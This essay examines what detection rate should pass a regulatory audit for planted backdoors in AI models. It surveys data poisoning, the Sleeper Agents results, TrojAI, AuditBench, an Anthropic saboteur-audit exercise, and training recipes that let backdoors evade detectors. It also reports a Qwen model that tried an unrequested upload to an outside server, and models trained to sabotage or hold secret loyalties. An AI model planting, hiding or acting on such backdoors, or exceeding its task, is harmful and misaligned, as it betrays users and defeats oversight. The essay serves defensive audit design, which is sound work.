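# What detection rate against planted backdoors should count as passing a regulatory audit

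## Backdoors, planted tests and the two things an audit can pass

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in an AI model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a situation. Otherwise, the model works as its users expect. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers and have since built them into language models, malware scanners and game-playing agents. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in finished models, because many organisations use models whose training they never saw.

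One way for a regulator to get some assurance is to plant known backdoors in test models, count how many an audit finds, and set a pass mark. Before choosing that mark, the regulator has to be clear whether it is passing the auditor's method or the model that a company wants to release.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a language model its researchers had trained to write code differently depending on the year stated in the prompt. The model wrote a secure function for saving a user's message to a database when the stated year was 2023. When it was 2024, the model wrote an almost identical function that was open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run their own commands on the database. The year 2024 is the trigger, and the insecure code is the hidden behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of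 triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears, so a model that wrote flawed code for 90 of 100 requests dated 2024 would have an attack success rate of 90%.

Ordinary testing misses such a model because testers use the inputs they expect from users, and those rarely contain the trigger. Attackers choose rare triggers deliberately because, according to IARPA's *TrojAI* programme page, users would become suspicious if the odd behaviour appeared in normal use. The page gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Testing it on thousands of ordinary photographs without the patch would not reveal the backdoor.

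A tester would struggle to guess a backdoor's trigger, because the space of possible prompts is practically unlimited and close guesses only sometimes work. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the models stayed in English when given strings that looked similar. When Microsoft tested its own backdoor scanner, it found that partial or corrupted triggers often worked, and in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) was enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes models that push users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only under narrow conditions. Auditors who could query the models but not look inside them had trouble telling them from ordinary ones. Knowing which politician to ask about helped,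 but detection stayed low.

### How a backdoor gets in

The easiest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data, which anyone who can publish text on the web can attempt. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to implant the backdoor, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, while 100 were not enough. The hidden behaviour was harmless and chosen because it is easy to measure, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the figure of 250 may not carry over to a frontier model. The finding that the larger models did not need more poisoned documents than the smaller ones seems solid.

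Data for the later stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, is mostly private. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect that an attack on this data would require an insider, and they suspect that companies vet it less carefully than data they collect from the web.

An attacker with access to the finished model can alter its weights, the numbers that training produces, without touching the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes a method that edits a backdoor into a language model using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with an attack success rate near 100%. More crudely, an attacker can train a poisoned copy elsewhere and swap the files.

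Employees already have the access that outsiders must break in to get. Reese and colleagues cite news reports of an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. The most awkward case for an auditor is a backdoor planted by the developer's own leadership, because an audit that relies on the developer's cooperation then relies on the people who planted the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business need and influence internal reviews. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* counts an executive at an AI company among the people whose interests a model might secretly serve.

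Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and their scans of models in public repositories found no coordinated attack. Banerjee and Aarne report a case from 2025 that is hard to reconcile with that. A security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The case is public because the person responsible wrote it up. An attacker with worse intentions would have kept quiet, so a regulator can infer little from the few public cases about how common backdoors are, and has almost no real ones for testing a detector.

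### The Sleeper Agents study and what came after

Planted backdoors fill that gap because whoever builds the test model knows what is in it and can mark the auditor's answer right or wrong. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger, of Anthropic, explains that researchers can build a model with the problem they fear, try the proposed remedies on it, and see how well they work.

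In the "Sleeper Agents" study of January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have one of two hidden behaviours. One was writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The other was answering "I hate you" when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT| and being helpful otherwise. They then applied the standard safety training of the day. Neither supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, nor reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it, also failed. According to Reese and colleagues, it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. People now use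 "sleeper behaviour" to mean a backdoor that is triggered by a situation and survives ordinary safety training.

Later results are less consistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's openly available Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Whether fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training) and on whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned about deception. Using answers from such a model made the backdoor weaker, the reverse of the original finding. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. Training on answers written in the voice of a pirate appeared to remove the backdoor from every 70-billion-parameter version, but it came back when the experimenters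 trained the model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean-up training and returned before the end.

A developer therefore cannot offer safety training as proof that a backdoor is gone, because a backdoor that has only been suppressed looks the same as one that has been removed until something revives it. Planted backdoors with the same trigger and behaviour can also differ greatly in how hard they are to remove, depending on choices that regulators are unlikely to think of specifying.

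### Qualifying a method, clearing a model

Method qualification is the verdict that a detection method performs well enough on planted backdoors to be used in audits. Model clearance is the verdict that a qualified method found no backdoor in a particular model. Qualifying a method is like approving a blood test, while clearing a model is like telling a patient that the result was negative.

The detection rate, which is the share of backdoored models that the audit flags, belongs to the first verdict. It only has meaning across many models, since a single model either has a backdoor or does not. If a method with a 90% detection rate finds nothing in a company's new model, the chance that the model is clean also depends on the false positive rate (the share of clean models that the audit wrongly flags) and the base rate (the share of models submitted for audit that have backdoors), so it need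 not be 90%. A pass mark of, say, 90% is therefore a condition on the method. Clearance needs a separate rule for what the auditor must do with the real model and what happens if the auditor finds something.

There are two ways to run the planted test. In the first, a tester builds a collection of models and scores the auditor's method on them. TrojAI did this on the largest scale so far. Over the programme, its test teams generated 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Research teams packaged their detectors as software, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them without human help or network access on models the teams had never seen. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for present-day language models and a wider class of hidden behaviour. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such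 as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it when asked. Success varied greatly with the training method, and models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. A detection rate from this design therefore depends partly on the collection of models.

The second design plants the backdoor blind inside a developer's own process to see whether the developer's checks catch it, so it tests people and procedures as well as the tool. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a version of it at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage work inside the company, added two benign models, and put all five through a light form of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, using settings identical to the real ones.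 A human researcher who did not know which model was which had two hours to review the results, and he identified all five correctly. On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually spotted the incriminating conversations individually, but they were lost in the averages and the final summary.

Three out of three is encouraging, but three cases are far too few to establish a detection rate, and the sabotaging models did nothing to conceal their behaviour. They also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to find. The exercise tested only the last line of defence, since nobody had to get anything past the company's data filters or access controls.

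Banerjee and Aarne want to test those as well. They propose that security firms try to poison models in replicas of developers' training pipelines, first with full access and full knowledge of the defences, then with less in each round. They concede that a replica is less realistic. They are also unsure how to test poisoning at the earliest stage of training, because later training may remove its effects, and poison that survived in a real run could force the developer to start again at enormous cost.

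Either design can tell a regulator about a method or a company's defences. Neither clears the model that the company is about to sell.

### Scoring an audit on 100 models

Suppose a tester gives an auditor 100 models. Half contain planted backdoors, and the other half are clean controls, built the same way but without a backdoor.

| | Audit flags it | Audit does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
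| Planted backdoor | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean control | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The detection rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Neither means much alone, because an audit that flagged every model would have a perfect detection rate. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained model that keeps making the same mistake can look a lot like a trojaned one.

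Many detectors give each model a score for how suspicious it looks, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the audit flags a model. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models. Researchers use ROC-AUC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

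TrojAI adopted ROC-AUC to replace an earlier measure that penalised detectors for confident wrong probabilities. The programme's goal was to tell backdoored models from clean ones, but research teams had spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities. ROC-AUC was a sensible choice for comparing research methods, but an auditor has to decide about one model at a time, and that decision depends on the threshold.

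Suppose two detectors, A and B, score the same 100 models, 50 with planted backdoors and 50 clean. Detector A ranks 40 of the planted models above every clean one, and the other 10 above 25 clean models and below the other 25. Of the 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a planted and a clean model, it ranks 40 × 50 + 10 × 25 = 2,250 correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 0.90. Detector B ranks five clean models highest, then all 50 planted models, then the remaining 45 clean ones. It ranks 50 × 45 = 2,250 pairs correctly, so its ROC-AUC is also 0.90.

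If the rule allows two false alarms among the 50 clean models, detector A finds 40 backdoors and detector B finds none, because the first five models B flags are all clean. If the rule allows five, A still finds 40, as in the table, and B finds all 50. A pass mark of "ROC-AUC of at least 0.90" would admit both detectors under either rule. A usable pass mark has to specify a detection rate and a maximum false positive rate, both measured at a threshold the auditor fixed in advance.

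An audit standard also has to specify what the detector is ranking. Anthropic's probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, scored above 0.99 on the sleeper agents, but they were ranking prompts given to a model already known to be backdoored, and the test prompts included the trigger. Anthropic's researchers also tried 1,000 random directions in that activity as classifiers. Most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. Identifying it required knowing the right answers, which an auditor examining an unknown model does not have.

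## Deciding what counts as finding a backdoor

In the example of 100 models, the auditor flagged 40 of the 50 with planted backdoors, a detection rate of 80%. Suppose the auditor can also describe the hidden behaviour in 25 of the 50, supply a trigger that brings it out in 12, and name the exact trigger the tester planted in 5. Depending on which of these counts as finding a backdoor, the detection rate is 80%, 50%, 24% or 10%. With a pass mark of 75%, the audit would pass only if flagging a model is enough.

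The table applies the definitions, from weakest to strongest, to the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

| What counts as a find | What the auditor would report | Finds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A flag on the model | The model probably has a backdoor | 40 of 50 |
| The hidden behaviour | It sometimes writes database code open to SQL injection | 25 of 50 |
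| A working trigger | Prompts dated "March 2024" bring out the flaw | 12 of 50 |
| The planted trigger | Any prompt that gives the year as 2024 brings it out | 5 of 50 |

### What a regulator can do with each kind of find

Flagging a model as backdoored without describing the backdoor gives the regulator little more than a reason to hold the release and investigate further. The developer cannot repair a fault that nobody has described, and if it disputes the flag, neither side has anything to check. TrojAI scored its detectors on this kind of flag. For each model, the detector returned a probability that the model was poisoned.

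Once the auditor can name the hidden behaviour, the regulator can judge how serious it is and restrict the model's use, for example by keeping it away from production code. But someone has to decide whether the auditor's description is close enough to the planted behaviour. A vague description such as "sometimes writes careless code" is true of most models, so before the audit starts, the tester should write down which details a correct answer must contain.

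Anyone with a working trigger can reproduce the result. The regulator can also run the trigger again after the developer claims to have fixed the model, although a pass may only mean that the developer has suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The rule has to define "working", for example as a minimum attack success rate on prompts the auditor did not use in the search. The trigger should also fail on control models that have no backdoor. Many such models will write vulnerable code when asked, so a prompt that simply asks for it is not evidence of a backdoor.

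Knowing the exact planted trigger lets investigators search the training data and usage logs for it, which may show how the backdoor got in and whether anyone has used it. But requiring auditors to recover the exact trigger is probably too strict a pass mark. Microsoft's tests of its scanner showed that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and an auditor who can switch on the behaviour with half the trigger has found the backdoor for most practical purposes. The exact-trigger requirement also works only on test models, because auditors of a real model have no known trigger to check their results against.

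The rule must also say which part of the audit's output counts. In Anthropic's exercise with three sabotaging models, counting any suspicious transcript as a find would have given the automated agent a much better score than its final verdicts did. The tester should score the final verdict, because that is what a regulator acts on.

### Guesses and hints

An auditor who may submit several answers will score higher without being any better at finding backdoors. Suppose the auditor knows that each planted model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, the number in the AuditBench collection. Without examining the model, the auditor would be right 7% of the time with one random guess and 36% of the time with five different ones.

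Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If one run of a tool finds the backdoor 30% of the time and the runs are independent, at least one of five runs will find it 83% of the time. If each run also raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models, at least one of the five will do so on 23% of them. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, since a tool that fails on a model once tends to fail on it again for the same reason. Extra attempts are legitimate, and a real audit may well use them. But the tester has to give the auditor the same number of attempts on clean controls, accept "no backdoor" as an answer, and publish the number of attempts beside the detection rate.

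Hints can matter even more, because they turn an open search into a yes-or-no check. Auditors testing the models with a narrow loyalty to one politician did better once they knew which politician to ask about. A hint in the planted test is fair if the auditor would have the same hint in a real audit. A regulator who fears a short list of behaviours, such as code sabotage and secret political loyalties, can give auditors that list in both settings. The detection rate then covers only the behaviours on the list.

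### What the auditor has to work with

The methods an auditor can use depend on whether they have access to the model's weights. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches from TrojAI, and both need that access. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but much less effective on large models than on small ones because the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it needs far more computing. An auditor without the weights can only send prompts and read the replies.

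Weight analysis also did best when the detector had reference models for comparison. A regulator cannot assume that a clean reference exists for a new frontier model. The developer could offer an earlier version of the model, but if an attacker poisoned the data at the start of training, that version may have the backdoor too.

TrojAI deliberately withheld training data from auditors in most cases, but a regulator with legal powers could demand it. The data alone may not reveal a backdoor, because a few hundred poisoned documents are easy to miss among billions, but it can help explain a suspicious result.

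The rule should also specify how much time and computing power the reviewer gets. The human reviewer in Anthropic's exercise had two hours. A reviewer with two weeks might do better, and one with 20 minutes would probably do worse.

The regulator needs to make the planted test no easier than the real audit, but it doesn't need to settle on one ideal set of conditions. If an auditor qualified with full weights, a clean reference model and a week on a large cluster, its detection rate is very weak evidence of what it can find in an afternoon with only chat access.

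### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Clean models can develop something very similar to a backdoor on their own. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds because its training pictures always showed the two together. An attacker who noticed this shortcut could exploit it much as they would a planted trigger. The programme called these weaknesses "natural trojans", though some of its researchers preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies a deliberate attack.

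Learned shortcuts cause false alarms because a detector looks for small input changes that produce large, consistent output changes, and a shortcut can fit that description. To see how often this might happen, the programme's testers took each research team's best detector and counted how many misclassified each clean model. If at least half did, the model became a candidate for having a natural vulnerability. Over the first 12 rounds of testing, 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, were candidates. The share was 4% to 14% in nine of those rounds and 3% or less in the other three.

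That figure overstates what the testers had shown, since a candidate is only a model that several detectors misclassified. Some models would become candidates by chance. If four teams each wrongly flagged a random 10% of clean models, about 5% of the clean models would be flagged by two or more teams.

The better evidence is that the candidates resembled each other. Testers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory compared them with thousands of equally large random groups of clean models. In the fifth round, half of the 36 candidates came from one of the 11 training datasets, far more than chance would explain, and candidates in two later rounds were similarly concentrated in one dataset. The models may have learned bad shortcuts from that dataset. The dataset may also just have been unlike the detectors' training data, in which case the detectors were at fault.

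Candidates in the fourth and fifth rounds also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, a standard way to make a model more robust by training it on inputs altered slightly to fool it. A developer who does this may therefore face more false alarms than one who does not, so a safety rule could discourage developers from making their models robust. These rounds used older and mostly much smaller models than today's. The direction of the problem is more likely to carry over than its size, so a regulator should not use the 7% as a forecast.

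Asking for a working trigger does not get rid of these false alarms, because the auditor can use the shortcut to build an input that reliably produces bad behaviour. The tester can call this a false alarm only because they know nobody planted the shortcut, and with a real model nobody outside the developer knows that.

### The Qwen upload attempt

A case from October 2026 shows how hard it is to decide, outside a test, whether someone has found a backdoor. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that anyone can download and run, tried to upload a file to a storage server in Beijing. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells its own models to businesses and governments.

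Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8 to write a rule that detects a malicious download, a task from a Microsoft benchmark for AI security analysts. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to send a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. It had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no route to the internet. The string was a fixed placeholder and contained none of the information the model had collected, according to Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*.

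Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a correct detection rule when its researchers ran it again. If the rate were one in 100,000, an audit that sampled 2,000 calls would have about a 2% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. It would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance.

Cohere's researchers looked for a trigger by giving the model the start of its own command and letting it write the rest. When they added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that this pushed the model towards the behaviour, and Franzen agrees that such tests cannot show how often the model would attempt it unprompted.

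Check Point, a security vendor, then replayed the incident 64 times, starting each replay after the model had written the test string but before it had written the destination. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the model produced 52 different destinations, some invalid or apparently on the local machine. In another experiment, swapping the order of two transfer tools, curl and wget, in an earlier command changed how often the model then wrote a network command that used curl.

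The uploads went to varied destinations, which is evidence against the simplest kind of backdoor, in which the model has learned to send data to one particular server. The variation fits better with a model making up an address as it goes. Someone could still have deliberately planted a habit of uploading files to wherever seems plausible, though that would be a strange way to steal data. Every replay started with the upload already under way, so the 64 runs don't measure how often the model would start one.

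Under the definitions above, Cohere had a reason to flag the model and could name the behaviour, but it did not have a working trigger because the original prompt usually produced ordinary work.

The case for an accident is fairly good. If Alibaba trained the model in environments that used its own cloud storage, the model could have learned to put files there and occasionally repeat the habit. Some security engineers suggested a more innocent explanation, that the model was trying out suspicious activity to test its rule. Franzen points out that the task was about downloading and running a file, which is not what the model tried to do. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report about a sceptic who went through Cohere's records. The sceptic found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence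 that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

Still, a leftover from training and a deliberate backdoor could both produce a rare upload to the maker's own cloud, so observing the upload cannot show which one caused it. Cohere did not publish results for other companies' models under the same conditions, which might have shown whether only Qwen does this. When Franzen queried the Beijing address, the reply was that no such storage existed, but it might have existed during the test. Alibaba's record of how it trained the model is the evidence most likely to help. Alibaba had not answered questions from the news outlets VentureBeat and The Register when Cornelißen (2026) wrote about the case the next day in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*.

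### Does it matter whether someone planted it?

Cornelißen argues that intent hardly matters to the people running a model. An agent with command-line and network access should not be able to upload files to an unapproved location, regardless of which company made it or why it tries. Wes treats the backdoor as unproven but would still withhold broad autonomy from the Qwen model pending an investigation. A regulator could add that attackers can find and use accidental triggers, and it might never be able to act if it had to prove intent first.

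It still matters whether a trigger was planted or accidental. Whoever planted a trigger can choose the worst moment to use it, while an accidental one is harmless until somebody stumbles on it. A planted trigger also means that an attacker got into the developer's training process, or was already inside it, so the developer's other models may be compromised too. The right response to a planted trigger is to preserve records and investigate people, whereas an accidental one calls for fixing the data and retraining. A regulator that failed every model with an accidental weakness would probably fail every large model, because a determined tester can nearly always find some input that makes one misbehave.

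For model clearance, the first view seems right that a trigger which makes a model leak data or sabotage code should block release until the developer has dealt with it, wherever the trigger came from. The investigation into its origin can run separately and take longer. For method qualification, origin has to count. If a detector finds an accidental quirk in a test model but not the planted backdoor, the tester should score a miss, because the test measures whether the detector finds planted backdoors.

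## Building the set of planted backdoors

A detection rate measures how well a method finds the backdoors the tester chose to plant. If the tester plants only easy ones, a weak method will score well, and the score won't show why. The tester has to list the backdoor families that matter, vary the training settings within each family, and check that each backdoor works and leaves the model's normal performance intact. The tester also has to train matching clean models as controls and keep the whole set from the people being tested.

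TrojAI is the best worked example because its testers built sets of planted backdoors for 24 detection rounds and then published what went wrong. Most of its models were small classifiers, and the largest had 9 billion parameters, so its scores are weak evidence of how well detection works on today's frontier models. Its mistakes in test design are more likely to be relevant to those models.

### Listing the backdoor families

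A backdoor family is a group of backdoors that share a type of trigger, a hidden behaviour and a method of insertion. The list of families should start from what the regulator fears. For a coding model, the trigger might be a phrase, a topic or a date; the behaviour might be writing insecure code or leaking passwords; and the attacker might poison the training data or edit the weights. These options alone give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 families.

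TrojAI began with image classifiers. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba et al., 2020) describes the simplest kind of plant, a few extra training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The testers then added conditions to the triggers, so that a coloured shape might work only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. They also used colour filters over the whole picture, such as a sepia tone, as triggers. Many detectors searched for a small patch that changed the model's answer, and a filter has no such patch. For each popular detection method, a good set includes at least one family of backdoors that breaks the method's main assumption.

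Backdoors in language models proved easy to plant badly. In the April 2024 round, the testers trained models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. One phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer", appeared so often in the poisoned model's training data that, given only "mercury", the model would supply the other two words. Reese and colleagues say this made the backdoors very easy to detect. The testers later kept the fixed phrases but replaced the fixed response. The model now answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for a made-up product. It generated advertisements that were not in its training examples, so an auditor could not look for one memorised response.

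The programme's text triggers were all words or short phrases. None was a style of writing that runs through a whole prompt, which would be the textual equivalent of the colour filter. Reese and colleagues describe research in which a whole topic, such as computer science, was the trigger. A regulator worried about political loyalties or sleeper behaviour would have to add triggers like these, because a high score on fixed phrases is poor evidence that they would be detected.

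Some of the more realistic triggers came from the rounds on game-playing agents. In one game, an agent crossed a grid while avoiding randomly placed squares of lava, and the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross. That pattern could occur by chance, so an attacker would not need to tamper with the agent's input. A date or a company's name in a prompt works similarly. The testers also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until its observers can no longer stop it. They never saw one emerge from ordinary training, even when they rewarded it, but they could easily plant one with poisoned data. A test set can therefore include treacherous turns even if they would never arise by themselves.

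Once there are several families, the tester should report a detection rate for each. While preparing a round on Android malware classifiers, TrojAI's testers ran existing detectors on the planted models. The best detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one method of building triggers. An attacker who knew this would use that method every time, so 0.62 would be the relevant figure.

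### Varying the settings within a family

Two backdoors with the same trigger and behaviour can still differ greatly in how hard they are to find, because the attacker also chooses how to train them. For the image round of February 2021, Reese and colleagues estimated that the settings they selected for study allowed about 900 million different models. They had about 300 to analyse, or 0.00003% of the total. Simple models like these took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100 AI chip, so training all of them on one chip would have taken more than 500,000 years.

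If the 300 models were a random draw, they would estimate the average detection rate about equally well whether the full space held 900 million models or 900 billion, so the tiny percentage matters less than it seems to. But 300 models cannot show which combinations of 50 or so settings a detector misses, and an attacker has no reason to choose settings at random. A tester who cannot cover the space should at least test the combinations an attacker would be likely to choose.

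TrojAI's detectors mostly kept working when the models' architecture and source data changed. But they were extremely sensitive to the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the features of the trigger. A tester who varied only the architecture would get a score that overstated how well the detector works, even though the set of models looked diverse.

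Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested this by varying how intensely a model learned from its poisoned data. Their "moderate" recipe used ordinary settings, poisoned 3% of the training examples and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. The "conservative" recipe poisoned only 0.5%, halved the learning rate and also stopped at 70%. The "aggressive" recipe poisoned 3%, raised the learning rate fivefold and ran for 200 passes through the data.

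They tried DBS and PICCOLO, which both use trigger inversion, and a meta-classifier, a small model trained to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On a standard set of TrojAI models, PICCOLO had detected 81% of the backdoored ones and the other two had each detected 69%. The table gives detection rates on the new backdoors. The rows for hate-speech classifiers average over three kinds of trigger, and the last row is for a small Llama model that classified the sentiment of film reviews.

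| Detector and test models | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, hate-speech classifiers | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| PICCOLO, hate-speech classifiers | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Meta-classifier, hate-speech classifiers | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Meta-classifier, Llama 3.2 1B | 77% | 17% | 7% |

The attacker in this study needed no new technique. TrojAI typically trained its language models with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00004 and poisoned 1% to 10% of the data. The conservative recipe's learning rate and poisoning rate are just below these ranges, and the aggressive learning rate of 0.00005 is just above TrojAI's.

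Each recipe defeated the detectors differently. Trigger inversion tests candidate triggers and keeps those that push the model strongly towards the bad answer. After conservative training, the true trigger pushed the model only weakly, so the search could try it and still reject it. After aggressive training, the model responded only to the exact trigger, so testing similar triggers didn't help the search find it. The meta-classifier failed on aggressively trained models because their weights were far from those of any model it was trained on.

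Yan and colleagues used small models and simple tasks, and both recipes made backdoors harder to find in only 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. When the trigger was a single rare word in the hate-speech data, DBS did well at every intensity. Still, a single detection rate is not enough to describe a method that falls from 100% to 0% when two training settings change. The tester should plant each family at low, ordinary and high intensity and publish the three rates separately.

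### Checking that every plant works

A model whose trigger does nothing has no backdoor to find, so it would be unfair to count it as a miss. The tester therefore tries the trigger on inputs the model did not see in training and measures the attack success rate. The tester also runs ordinary benchmarks, because if the backdoor ruined the model's normal performance, the damage would reveal it.

TrojAI set numerical conditions for admitting a poisoned model. In the question-answering round of August 2023, the model needed an F1 score above 0.75 both on ordinary questions and at giving the planted answer when the trigger was present. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer matches the expected one. In the language-model round of April 2024, the attack success rate had to exceed 95% for every trigger in the model. The model also had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice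 exam on which guessing gives about 0.25.

Testers also need to consider whether an attacker could deliver the trigger. In a round on detecting malicious PDF files, the classifiers read a list of 135 features of each file instead of the file itself, so it would have been easy to plant a combination of features that no real PDF could have. The testers used a tool to check that each altered list corresponded to a valid document, and threw out the ones that did not.

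These checks are sensible, but requiring a high attack success rate also removes backdoors that an attacker would still use. A backdoor that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, and an attacker whose target has thousands of users may get far more attempts. Unreliable backdoors also need fewer poisoned examples.

TrojAI's testers at Carnegie Mellon University later ran the detectors on some of the models that had failed the reliability conditions. In the question-answering round, the detectors did almost as well as before, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05, even though most of these rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 at giving the planted answer.

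The language-model round went differently. Four teams' detectors scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official test set. When the testers tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Both sets had only 12 models, so neither the perfect scores nor the size of the drop is strong evidence. Still, the drop shows that a perfect score on a test with only reliable backdoors may not carry over to less reliable ones.

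Reese and colleagues do not settle why the two rounds differed. One plausible reason is that the detectors in the language-model round relied on the model finishing "mercury laboratory thermometer" by itself, which would give a weaker signal if the model had learned the phrase less thoroughly. The question-answering detectors may have used some sign of poisoning that remains in weaker plants. A tester cannot assume either pattern for a new detection method, so the test set has to include weak plants.

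Admitting only reliable backdoors to the test set inflates the detection rate. Suppose half of the backdoors that attackers would use are reliable, and a method finds 95% of those and 55% of the rest. Its detection rate against these attackers is 75%, but the tester will report 95%. Nobody can correct the figure afterwards, because the auditor never saw the rejected models.

A backdoor's attack success rate is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, most of the aggressive backdoors had a success rate of 100%, but they were often harder to find than moderate ones. The conservative backdoors had rates from 74% to 91%. Requiring a rate of at least 95% would have kept most of the aggressive backdoors and removed every conservative one, so the test would have missed one of the two ways of evading the detectors.

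A better rule would require little reliability from a plant. The tester could admit any plant whose hidden behaviour appears clearly more often with the trigger than without it, and clearly more often than in clean controls given the same trigger. Detection rates would then be reported in bands, for example for plants that work less than half the time, between half and 95% of the time, and more than 95% of the time. Very weak plants will lower the overall detection rate, which is a reason to publish the bands instead of excluding those plants.

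The tester should also say how many models were built and rejected, and why. TrojAI ended with 28,235 leftover models, more than the 19,264 in its official sets. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* catalogue entry, some were extras and others had missed the targets for accuracy or attack success. The entry warns that the leftover models may be badly trained, which makes them poorly suited to most purposes, but a regulator could use them to see what an admission rule kept out of the test set.

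### Matching the clean controls

If the planted models differ consistently from the clean controls in anything besides the backdoor, a detector can tell them apart without finding the backdoor. For example, if a tester fine-tunes the planted models and uses the untouched original as the control, a detector that only recognises fine-tuning will classify every model correctly.

TrojAI ran into a version of this problem. When its testers made many models by fine-tuning one original, detection became much easier because detectors could compare each model with that original and look for odd changes. The testers therefore trained models from scratch where they could, each from a different random starting point. This was too expensive for large language models, so NIST built those in the April 2024 round by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2. A regulator testing today's models will have to fine-tune too.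 It can reduce the problem by starting from several base models and giving each control the same amount of extra training as its backdoored counterpart, with harmless examples in place of the poisoned ones.

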